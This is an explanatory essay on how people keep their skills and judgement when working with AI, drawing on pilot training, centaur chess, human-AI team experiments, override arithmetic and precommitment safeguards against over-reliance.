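US regulators have used both requirements and advice to maintain pilots' skills. In 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo after the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground. Congress then ordered new training, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). This rule requires pilots to practise stall recovery, slow flight and manual arrivals and departures in a simulator.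 It also added two hours of classroom training for pilots who are qualifying and 30 minutes to each refresher course. Airlines had to give remedial training to pilots who performed poorly, and they had five years to comply.

For everyday flights, the FAA only gave advice. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it asked airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit and to let the captain decide when they do. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

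It is hard to tell whether any of this worked. The FAA found 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the required training might have prevented or made less severe, but that was a forecast of the training's benefits. Other safety measures were introduced at about the same time, so a later fall in accidents wouldn't show that the training caused it. In 2022 the FAA was still planning to survey airlines on how they had used its advice, according to its *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*. Aviation therefore offers a model for organising practice, but it hasn't established how many hours of practice people need.

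### Choosing which skills to keep

Practice takes time, so no team can keep every skill. A skill is worth maintaining if it meets at least one of three conditions.

- **People need it when the tool fails.** This depends on how long the work can wait. A doctor in the middle of an examination can't wait for the AI to come back, but someone writing a monthly report usually can.
- **People need it to check the tool.** Checking may take less skill than doing the whole task. Few people still need long division on paper, but anyone who works with figures needs to estimate well enough to notice a misplaced decimal point.
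- **People value it for itself.** Bainbridge observed that skill is a large part of a worker's status. An engineer who enjoys designing algorithms has a reason to continue even if an AI does it faster.

Other skills can go, as much of mental arithmetic did. A software team might sort its skills like this.

| Skill | Reason to keep it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a fault in the team's own system | Tool failure and checking | Practise regularly |
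| Reading code and predicting what it will do | Checking | Practise regularly |
| Designing algorithms by hand | Some engineers value it | Leave it to them |
| Remembering a library's exact commands | None, since the documentation lists them | Let it go |

The pilots' results suggest spending most of the practice time on diagnosis, planning and keeping track of a situation, because these skills seem to fade faster than well-learned physical ones.

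### Practice, rotation and tests

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." The main proposals are scheduled practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and regular unaided tests. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it.

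A fixed schedule for practice is safer than leaving practice optional. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation, but most of the pilots Casner studied never turned all of it off.

Rotation alone may not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish doctors were in effect already rotating, since they did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If AI did cause their decline, this unaided work didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors seldom find out when they have missed an adenoma. Bainbridge argued that people build this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback, so unaided practice should end by showing people what they missed.

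In a clinic, switching off a helpful AI for practice could harm patients, and ordinary results are too noisy to reveal a decline quickly. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 800 unaided examinations before and another 800 after. Recorded examinations with known findings avoid both problems, because doctors can search many of them in an afternoon and then see what they missed.

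### A schedule for a software team

Suppose a team of six engineers uses AI agents for most of its coding and wants to keep its ability to find faults. Each engineer works 480 hours in a 12-week quarter.

| Activity | How often | Hours per engineer per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on an old fault without AI | Two hours every three weeks | 8 |
| A turn fixing new, non-urgent bugs without AI | One six-hour day every six weeks | 12 |
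| Unaided test | Eight old faults, 30 minutes each | 4 |
| **Total** | | **24 (5% of working time)** |

Half of this time goes on bugs that the team would have to fix anyway, though the work will probably take longer without AI.

In a practice session, an engineer might get an old version of the program in which orders placed near midnight have the wrong date. She reads the code and the logs, and writes down what she thinks is wrong before looking at anything else. She then compares her answer with the original fix and asks the AI for its diagnosis. If she suspected the database but the cause was a time-zone setting, she learns to check that setting next time.

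For the tests, the team leader draws faults at random from the team's records, leaving out any that the engineer worked on. The measure of decline is how many of the 48 faults the whole team solves. Eight faults are too few to judge one person, and the results should stay out of appraisals. The first test should come before the team adopts the AI. If the team already uses it, testing can still detect further decline, but not the skill people have already lost.

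Suppose the team solves 36 faults, or 75%, in the first test. It gets more practice if it scores 31 or lower in two quarterly tests in a row. If nobody's skill had changed, a single score that low would still occur by chance about one time in seven, and two in a row about one time in 18. Waiting for two low scores reduces false alarms, but the team would miss a real fall to 60% almost half the time in the first two tests after it.

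When the trigger is met, the leader first checks whether new staff or a major change to the program could explain the lower scores. If not, each engineer does eight practice sessions a quarter instead of four, which raises the total to 32 hours. If scores hold steady for a year, the team can try halving the sessions to see whether scores drop, since nobody yet knows how much practice this skill needs.

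## Deciding what the human contributes: the centaur model

Workers who keep their skills still have to decide where to use them. Often an AI produces the answers and a person reviews them all, but this review can make the results worse if the AI is already good. In the centaur model, the human directs the work and assigns each part to whichever of the two does it better. The idea comes from chess, where people have tried it for almost 30 years and every game has a clear result.

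### Chess with a computer partner

*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC running chess software, a format he called Advanced Chess. The software caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on their plans. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Ten games are too few to prove this, but a tool available to everyone plausibly makes the skill it replaces less valuable.

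In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a grandmaster who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

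Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or from the moves their chess programs agreed on, and each analysed different ones. When either found something promising, they compared it across programs whose behaviour in particular kinds of position they knew well. They sometimes overruled the programs. In one game of the final, which they won, nearly every program ranked a pawn move first, but they moved their queen because they thought it would disrupt their opponent's only sensible plan.

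Kasparov concluded from the tournament that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone," and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. But "weak" understates the winners' skill. Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of computer games. The winners' ratings measured how well they played alone, and the tournament rewarded a different skill.

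Later events suggest that the result wasn't a fluke. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008. One of those winners was a Hydra entry, which counts as a centaur only if its operators helped choose the moves. Even so, human-machine teams were still winning about a decade after a machine beat the world champion.

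### After the engines pulled away

Chess programs, or engines, kept improving. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs puts the rating of the leading engine, Stockfish, at about 3653, nearly 800 above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever. With a rating gap of 800, the stronger side should score about 99% of the available points in their games, though the comparison is rough because engines and humans earn their ratings against different opponents. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

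The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that the human's main job had been to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed. The programs then became so strong that having a human decide was no longer worthwhile. Researchers later got better play by combining up to ten chess systems than by using one alone, but a program rather than a person chose among them.

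Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days for each move and the rules allow engines, so in effect every serious player is a centaur. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes games he won by finding moves whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines of the time to detect. Engines based on neural networks have since removed most of these opportunities. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the final that began in December 2024 had finished by August 2026, all as draws.

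The draws don't prove that the humans add nothing, because a small improvement may never change a result when both sides hardly ever make a mistake. But a player now has very little chance of winning by adding human judgement to an engine.

### Centaurs, cyborgs, self-automators and reverse centaurs

Outside chess, people often call any use of AI at work a centaur, which hides large differences in who does the thinking. Three other terms help to distinguish these uses. Suppose a consultant has to write a market report.

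| Arrangement | How the work is shared | The consultant's report |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | The human divides the task and directs it | She chooses the questions and writes the recommendations, and the AI gathers and tabulates sales figures |
| Cyborg | Human and AI take turns within each step | She starts a paragraph, the AI continues it, and she rewrites half and asks for objections |
| Self-automator | The human hands over the whole task | She pastes in the client's email and forwards whatever the AI writes |
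| Reverse centaur | The human serves the machine and takes the blame | The AI writes 40 reports a day, and she must approve them all by evening and answer for any mistakes |

The self-automator is surrendering, but the cyborg is harder to classify. She may examine one sentence closely and accept the next without thinking, and afterwards she may not know which ideas were hers. A centaur keeps a fixed boundary between her work and the machine's, which makes it easier to test whether each is doing its part well.

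The writer Cory Doctorow coined "reverse centaur" for a person who serves as a "squishy meat appendage for an uncaring machine". A software developer quotes this definition in *Guarding against reverse centaurs*, a 2026 blog post, and worries about creating such jobs for others. The developer imagines a tool that extracts figures from messy documents while an employee checks them. This works until the employer notices that the tool can do days of work in minutes and gives the employee more documents. At 2,000 documents in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. She can no longer check them properly but is still responsible for them, so the developer calls her a "risk-sink". It might be better for the senders to use a consistent format that ordinary software can read without errors.

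This can happen without anyone intending it. Barry and Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe "minotaur drift", in which people under pressure give authority to machines that were supposed to work under human oversight. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza. In their account, people were meant to control it deliberately but came to use it to offload the decision. Their article makes an argument and doesn't measure the effect, but it describes the same pressure as in the document office, where the machine works faster than anyone can check and stopping to think holds everyone up.

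### When a team beats its better member

A team can improve on the human without improving on the machine. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, sets out the difference in two formulas. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, then

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A).

Augmentation is the gain from a human and an AI working together over the human working alone. Synergy is their gain over whichever of the two does better alone. If augmentation is positive but synergy is negative, the pair does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

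A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if each knows something the other doesn't and someone can tell whose answer to use. Suppose a travel insurer has a claims handler and an AI separately decide whether each of 200 old claims with known outcomes should be paid.

| Who was right | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both | 156 |
| Only the handler | 14 |
| Only the AI | 24 |
| Neither | 6 |

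The handler is right on 170 claims and the AI on 180. They disagree on 38 claims, of which the handler is right on 14 and the AI on 24. She can add at most 14 to the AI's total, for 194 right, if she settles every disagreement correctly. If she settles them by tossing a coin, the team gets about 175 right, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to settle at least 25 of the 38 correctly, because always siding with the AI would get 24 right.

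Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the same two conditions in simulated chess. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a good human amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two selected different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. At first the players were about equally strong. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 40% of the points and Leela alone scored 35%.

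- With a strong engine as manager, the team scored up to 50%.
- A manager that had started with no knowledge of chess, but had trained on this pair's games, scored 54%.
- An "oracle" that could simulate how the opponent would reply scored 80%.

So the two players could have helped each other a great deal, but the usable managers achieved only part of that gain. The strong engine would have scored 94% playing alone, yet it managed the pair less well than the program trained on their games. Knowledge of the team's strengths mattered more than skill at chess, which fits the New Hampshire amateurs' account of their success.

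Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela much stronger. At the two widest gaps in strength, neither usable manager could beat Leela alone. The oracle still could, so the weaker player had something to add, but the usable managers couldn't tell when to follow it. The oracle could not exist in a real game, and Maia is only a model of a human, so these scores don't predict how well people would do. But they suggest that a human's knowledge can remain useful in principle even when no one can tell when to rely on it.

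People also look for signs that an AI is right, and may rely on bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its conclusion from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed. People who could see that the conclusions agreed followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree didn't change how often people followed it. Trusting agreement was reasonable, since it may well be a useful sign outside the experiment. But a team needs to check whether a sign separates right answers from wrong ones before using it to settle disagreements.

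### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

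The results depended on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans were better, the combination outperformed them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
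| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling a machine that could tell them apart. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why the second condition fails just when the AI becomes strong.

Those experiments used AI that is now outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026, they had results from 420 papers. Even with better AI, the pattern was the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

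The second comparison rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 of about 450 experiments also measured the AI alone, so most recent trials can't show whether the human improved on it. Comparing a team with whichever member scored higher is also slightly unfair to the team, since the higher score is sometimes partly luck. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably includes little evidence about the newest models. Some tasks also need both members. For example, an AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy can't steer the camera, so comparing the team with the AI alone makes no sense.

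In most of the older experiments, the human and the AI each gave a complete answer and the human made the final choice. Only three gave them separate parts decided in advance. The most useful finding for anyone planning work comes from the 2026 analysis, in which teams that divided the labour did better, whether compared with humans alone or with the better member of the team. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with divided labour may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. But it fits the condition for synergy, because people who divide the work sensibly in advance have fewer disagreements to settle case by case.

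### When review makes an accurate AI worse

In Study 1 of Shaw and Nave's rigged-chatbot experiments, people overrode 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. If an AI gave 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, reviewers who overrode at these rates would override about 69 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

- They overturn about 69 right answers (7.3% of 950).
- They overturn about 10 wrong answers (20.2% of 50).
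- About 40 wrong answers get through.

Even if all ten overturned errors become right answers, accuracy falls from 95% to about 89%. The reviewers have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they are nearly three times as likely to reject a wrong one. Accuracy still falls because there are so many more right answers for them to reject by mistake.

Review helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the questions, the break-even point is where

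0.073 × *p* = 0.202 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.202 / 0.275, or about 73%. With the pay and feedback of Study 3, people overrode 7.8% of right answers and 42.3% of wrong ones. The break-even then rises to 0.423 / 0.501, or about 84%.

This compares people who have an AI with the AI alone, whereas the 36% break-even calculated earlier compared them with people who didn't have one. The table shows the change in right answers per 1,000, assuming that every overturned error becomes a right answer.

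| AI right on | Study 1 rates | Study 3 rates, with pay and feedback | How many times likelier reviewers must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +37 | +122 | 1.5 |
| 80% | −18 | +22 | 4 |
| 90% | −46 | −28 | 9 |
| 95% | −59 | −53 | 19 |
| 99% | −70 | −73 | 99 |

The last column is the AI's right answers divided by its wrong ones. The people in Study 1 had a ratio of about 2.8, and those with pay and feedback had one of about 5.4. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would have needed a ratio above 19.

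The true break-even is lower because overriding a wrong answer doesn't always produce a right one. Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, people who overrode a wrong answer got the right one about 73% of the time. If that rate applied to both groups, the break-even would be about 67% for Study 1 and 80% with pay and feedback.

However, these rates come from an assistant that was wrong half the time, on puzzles that tempt people to reject the right answer. Reviewers of a better assistant would probably overturn fewer right answers. If they overturned only 1% of right answers and still 20.2% of wrong ones, review would help as long as the AI was right less than about 95% of the time. But they might also become less watchful and catch a smaller share of its errors. The 73% figure is therefore not a rule for other work, but a team can put its own override rates into the same formula.

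The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank might accept delaying 69 honest payments to stop ten fraudulent ones. And if an override only sends an answer for a second check, overriding the 69 right answers takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Still, the arithmetic shows that adding a human reviewer can reduce accuracy in some cases.

### How good AI is by itself

These problems matter more now that AI can do much more work alone. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

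AI alone still falls short of a professional on more than half of these projects. The experiments suggest that these are the projects where a person can add the most. But a client can't tell from the average whether AI alone would match a professional on a particular project, and the range of projects where it does has changed a lot in 13 months.

AI is further ahead in some work that people expected to keep, including deciding what to try next, which is a large part of the human's role in a centaur. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled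 about every three months since December 2025.

Neither result shows how well a human and an AI would have done together. An expert might still have improved on the AI's choice of experiments by rejecting the occasional bad one, but the chess simulations suggest that bad choices become very hard to recognise when the gap in skill between human and AI is wide.

### Are centaurs a passing phase?

The chess record is the best argument that centaurs are temporary. Humans first contributed strategy, then the choice between engines, and then hardly anything that changed a result. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* explains why this can happen to any task with a fixed goal. As the machine improves, the human has fewer chances to correct it but just as many chances to spoil a good answer. On this view, a task suits a centaur for only a few years before AI can do it alone, and people who build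 careers on being the human half are making a mistake.

The same review also presents the opposing case, citing a study by Krakowski and colleagues (2023) of conventional, centaur and engine chess tournaments. Once players had strong engines, skill at ordinary chess predicted success less well, but skill at choosing and tuning the engines began to matter. According to the review, people are likely to remain useful in setting objectives, selecting tools, handling exceptions and governing the process.

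Some of these roles are safer than others. Selecting tools and handling exceptions depend on being better than the machine at some judgement, and in Cowen's example a program takes over tool selection. Setting goals is different, but chess can't show whether people would keep that role, because the rules set the players' goal. An insurer, however, has to decide whether to be generous to bereaved customers who miss a deadline. An AI can predict what each option would cost, but a more accurate prediction doesn't settle how generous the firm wants to be.

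People can also supply context that the AI lacks. A manager may know that a client is about to merge with a rival, which no file mentions. However capable the AI is, it can't use that fact until someone provides it. But once the manager has written it down, the AI may apply it better than she would. She therefore contributes by supplying the information before the AI starts, and knowing it gives her no special ability to correct the AI's answer.

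Responsibility may be the human role that lasts longest, because people can still hold a human to account when the AI is more accurate. It is also the most dangerous role to keep if it is the only one. Someone who answers for decisions she can neither understand nor change is a reverse centaur, however senior she is. Whoever is responsible therefore needs real power over the work, such as deciding which tasks the AI may do and stopping it when the results are bad.

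The two views are more compatible than they look. Centaurs are probably a passing phase for any narrow task where the goal is fixed and the AI keeps improving, though in chess the phase lasted a long time. People's authority to set goals and answer for results doesn't depend on outperforming the AI, but it can shrink if they stop exercising it.

### Dividing up the insurer's claims

If the insurer lets the AI decide every claim and has the handler review each decision, the team may do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that in a trial on the same 200 claims, she settles 20 of her 38 disagreements with the AI correctly. The team then gets 176 claims right, compared with 180 for the AI alone.

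She looks for a pattern in the disagreements and finds that 14 involved handwritten documents.

| Disagreements | Handler right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten documents (14) | 11 | 3 |
| Everything else (24) | 3 | 21 |

If she decides the claims with handwritten documents and the AI decides the rest, the team gets 156 + 11 + 21 = 188 right, or 94%. That beats the AI's 90% and her own 85%, and nobody has to judge whose answer to use on each claim. The pattern may be partly luck because she found it by looking for one, so she should test the rule on another 200 claims before relying on it.

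This score doesn't measure her other contributions. She writes down how the firm wants to treat hardship cases, tells the AI about an airline strike that will produce unusual claims, and decides when to suspend automatic payments. She also repeats the test whenever the insurer changes the model. If a new model reads handwriting better than she does, the rule that had improved the team's results will start to make them worse.

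## Choosing between self-restraint and structural protection

Once a person has decided which part of a task to do herself, she still has to do it on days when the AI could do it faster. She can rely on self-restraint each time, or on a structural protection built into the tool, workflow or organisation. A safeguard counts as structural if it would still hold when the user is tired, hurried and already convinced that the AI is right.

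Conviction is the hardest of these conditions to guard against because the AI's answer can produce it, as when participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments gained confidence from the AI. A safeguard that depends on the user feeling some doubt will therefore often fail.

### One rule at five strengths

Suppose a grants officer at a charitable foundation scores applications from 1 to 10, and an AI assistant can recommend a score for each. Her rule is "I form my own view before I ask the AI." She or the foundation can apply this rule at any of five levels of strength.

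| Strength | What happens | Who can undo it, and how easily | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | She decides to score each application before asking | She can, instantly, and nobody will know | The effort of deciding again each time |
| Reminder | A note above the chat box asks whether she has a score yet | She can, by ignoring it or clicking it away | A moment's attention, until she stops seeing it |
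| Default setting | Each application opens with the assistant hidden | She can, with two clicks, but it hides again for the next one | A few seconds |
| Gate | The assistant's score appears only after she has entered her own score and a reason | Only the software's administrator can remove it, but she can type anything to get past | Several minutes per application, including the easy ones |
| No AI at that stage | The foundation does its first round of scoring without AI | Only management can change the procedure, but she could use her phone | All the help the AI would have given in that round |

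The resolution and the reminder both fail the test, because someone who is sure the AI is right will abandon the resolution and dismiss the reminder. The default setting partly passes. It protects an officer who is too tired to change it, but not one who is in a hurry and wants the answer. The gate and the AI-free round work in all three conditions, although the gate only ensures that the officer enters a score, not that she thinks about it.

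Workers can also set up structural protection without their employer. The officer could ask a colleague to set a password on the assistant and unlock it each afternoon, after she has finished scoring.

### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. He needs self-restraint only once, before the singing starts. Economists call this precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices.

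Thomas Schelling and Robert Strotz independently introduced to economics, in 1956, the idea of limiting one's own future choices. Schelling wrote about bargaining, where a negotiator gains strength by making it impossible to give way. Strotz modelled a person whose preferences change over time and who may therefore gain by restricting her later choices. In a 1978 essay on what he called "egonomics", Schelling treated self-control as a contest between two selves who want different things at different times. His examples include putting the alarm clock across the room and giving a friend authority over one's cigarettes.

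The philosopher Jon Elster gave a stricter definition in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People bind themselves when they make a decision now that makes another decision more likely later. That first decision must set something in motion in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It must also be easier to carry out than resisting temptation would be later, which is a good reason to set up a gate in a quiet week rather than the night before a deadline.

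In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster changed his mind about one application of the idea, arguing that people who write constitutions are mostly binding others, not themselves. Ulysses likewise restricted his crew by ordering them to plug their ears with wax. A manager who installs a gate can't defend it as the team's own precommitment unless the team agreed to it.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how access to AI could leave a person worse off even if she never uses it. Economists normally assume that an extra option can't hurt a rational person, since she can ignore it. The paper models a researcher choosing between a short project with a quick reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. AI makes success more likely for a researcher with little skill, but prevents learning by doing. Unused AI can do harm in this model if quick rewards are tempting and resisting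 them takes effort. This is a theoretical result, and in the same model AI can also lead researchers to acquire more skill. But it points to a burden of self-restraint that is easy to overlook. An officer who resists the assistant 30 times a day may be worn out by the effort, even if she never gives in.

### Do self-imposed limits work?

In the best-known experiments on this question, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether people would set themselves deadlines with penalties, and whether these would help (*Procrastination, deadlines, and performance*, 2002). In one study, 60 people had three weeks to correct three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own, and some had only a final deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch found that people did set themselves binding deadlines,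 but that the deadlines people chose worked less well than the evenly spaced ones.

Later studies have not supported this result. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the study with 120 people and found that deadlines of either kind made almost no difference. According to a 2024 draft of the replication, everyone in the original study submitted all three texts. In the replication, 51 people never submitted the first, and only 54 submitted all three. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) also found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination on a long task nor helped more people finish it.

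Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, also found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that deadlines did not increase the share who finished. The evidence that people want to bind themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so helps them.

Deadlines, though, are a weak form of binding because they penalize lateness without making anyone start. A gate requires people to do the work before they get the answer, so we can't infer much about gates from the failure of deadlines. That failure does show that a limit can be popular with the people who choose it and still achieve nothing.

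### What self-restraint does well

The officer's personal rule also covers the chatbot on her phone and whichever tool replaces the current one next year, while the foundation's gate works only in the foundation's software. She can also adapt her rule to the task. The gate would make her score even a plainly ineligible application, a step she could skip without any loss. By relying on her rule, the foundation also treats her as an adult who can judge her own work.

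Osmani's working rules for software engineers are a good example. Before he gives an agent a substantial task, he forms a rough expectation of the result, such as whether the change should take three lines or fifty, or which module contains the bug. If the agent's answer is different, he has to work out which of them is wrong. He also recommends:

- reviewing the agent's code as if a junior colleague had written it
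- asking the model to argue against its own answer
- asking for explanations before code when learning something new
- writing some code without the agent every week
- not letting the agent write code when too tired to evaluate it

Forming an expectation takes seconds and works with any tool. The rule about tiredness is harder to keep, because tired people have to notice that they are tired. Osmani knows that habits have limits, and pairs them with changes to the workflow. An agent should end each task with evidence, such as a test that runs, and changes should be small enough to read (about 100 lines as a guide). He also suggests writing down the usual excuses for skipping a step, each with a rebuttal, before anyone is tempted to use them.

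Whether such measures are structural depends on how the team enforces them. A 100-line limit on changes is self-restraint if engineers may ignore it, but structural if a system rejects longer changes. The programmer Mario Zechner, quoted in *11 posts tagged “cognitive-debt”* (Willison, 2026), tells engineers to limit how much code their agents write each day to what they can properly review. An engineer can rely on self-restraint to stay within that limit or enforce it with a spending cap on her account. Osmani's and Zechner's rules come from their own experience, and nobody has tested them as a set.

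Some evidence suggests that people can restrain themselves. Bisin and Hyndman found that students prone to procrastination put off a single task but controlled themselves when tasks were repeated. If the same is true of AI use, people are more likely to follow a rule they apply every day than one they need twice a year.

Supporters of self-restraint also argue that it builds a habit, while structure only compels behaviour. *HelpCoach* (2026) offers limited support for this. The study tested a tool that guides students towards asking an AI for targeted help. Students who used it retained more than those who didn't, with an average gain of 1.9 points compared with 0.3. But their ratings of how well they regulated their own learning did not improve measurably more than the other group's. The tool helped them learn the subject, but it isn't clear that they would behave any differently once it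 was removed. The study was small, and its questionnaire may have missed a new habit.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Tim Requarth, who teaches scientists to write, spent three years developing guidelines for using AI well. In *Why AI Guidelines Aren't Enough*, he calls this the easy problem and says the hard one is that people who understood the guidelines perfectly still broke them. One graduate student started by having ChatGPT correct her grammar, then gradually let it write her dissertation and do some of the thinking. She knew this was wrong, but she had deadlines and was writing in a second language.

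Requarth argues that to resist a shortcut, people need to know which uses of AI are harmful, notice when they are about to slip into one, and have enough energy left to stop. Teaching supplies only the knowledge. Someone working at two in the morning before a deadline may notice what she is doing and do it anyway. Requarth draws on what he has seen in his students and colleagues, so his argument can't show how common the problem is.

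In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) asked 98 German pupils aged 14 and 15 what they wanted from an AI mathematics tutor, then recorded how they used it. About 70% wanted it to check their understanding, and only 12% wanted just the final solutions. But wanting explanations or checks did not predict asking for them. Only wanting the solutions clearly predicted behaviour. These results are preliminary because an AI model classified the pupils' messages and human experts were still checking its work. The pupils may also have ticked the answers they thought adults wanted.

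In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities and found no sign that people grow out of this with experience. Students who made more routine use of AI reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. The link was strongest for reflection, which was 0.66 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra use. The links were not significantly different for senior students or for those with more experience of AI. Students who were keen on technology and confident with computers used AI more and reported less engagement with their coursework.

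The survey measured students only once, so those who already disliked reflection may have used AI more. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that experience offers no protection. Still, teachers have no reason, based on these results, to expect the problem to go away on its own. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be responding sensibly to courses that reward finished work and rarely penalise shallow understanding.

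A workplace can create the same incentives. In *Cognitive surrender is a management problem*, the blogger rlsutter replies to Osmani that engineers can't stay disciplined on their own in a company that promotes people for the amount of code they ship. An engineer who stops to form her own view ships less, and the measures managers see don't record what she understood. The post offers no data and overlooks Osmani's structural suggestions, but its logic is hard to fault, since fewer people will keep a resolution if keeping it means losing a promotion.

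To fix this, rlsutter proposes rewarding understanding too. Before promoting an engineer, managers would ask her to explain, without AI, how a system she recently worked on fits together. She would also have to explain, for each fix she proposes, what was wrong and why the change solves it. These measures would give her more reason to restrain her use of AI, but they wouldn't force her to think in any particular case. Pay and feedback had a similar, partial effect in Shaw and Nave's third study.

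### A help button for chess players

The most direct evidence comes from a 12-week trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. They recruited 216 chess club members, all with at least a year of training, to practise at home on a website. Everyone received automatic tips at critical moments in their games. A randomly chosen half also had a button they could press to get more help whenever they wanted.

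Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Those with the button used it about five times a game at first and 11 times by the last week. They also played 24% fewer training games, so part of their smaller improvement may have come from practising less. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

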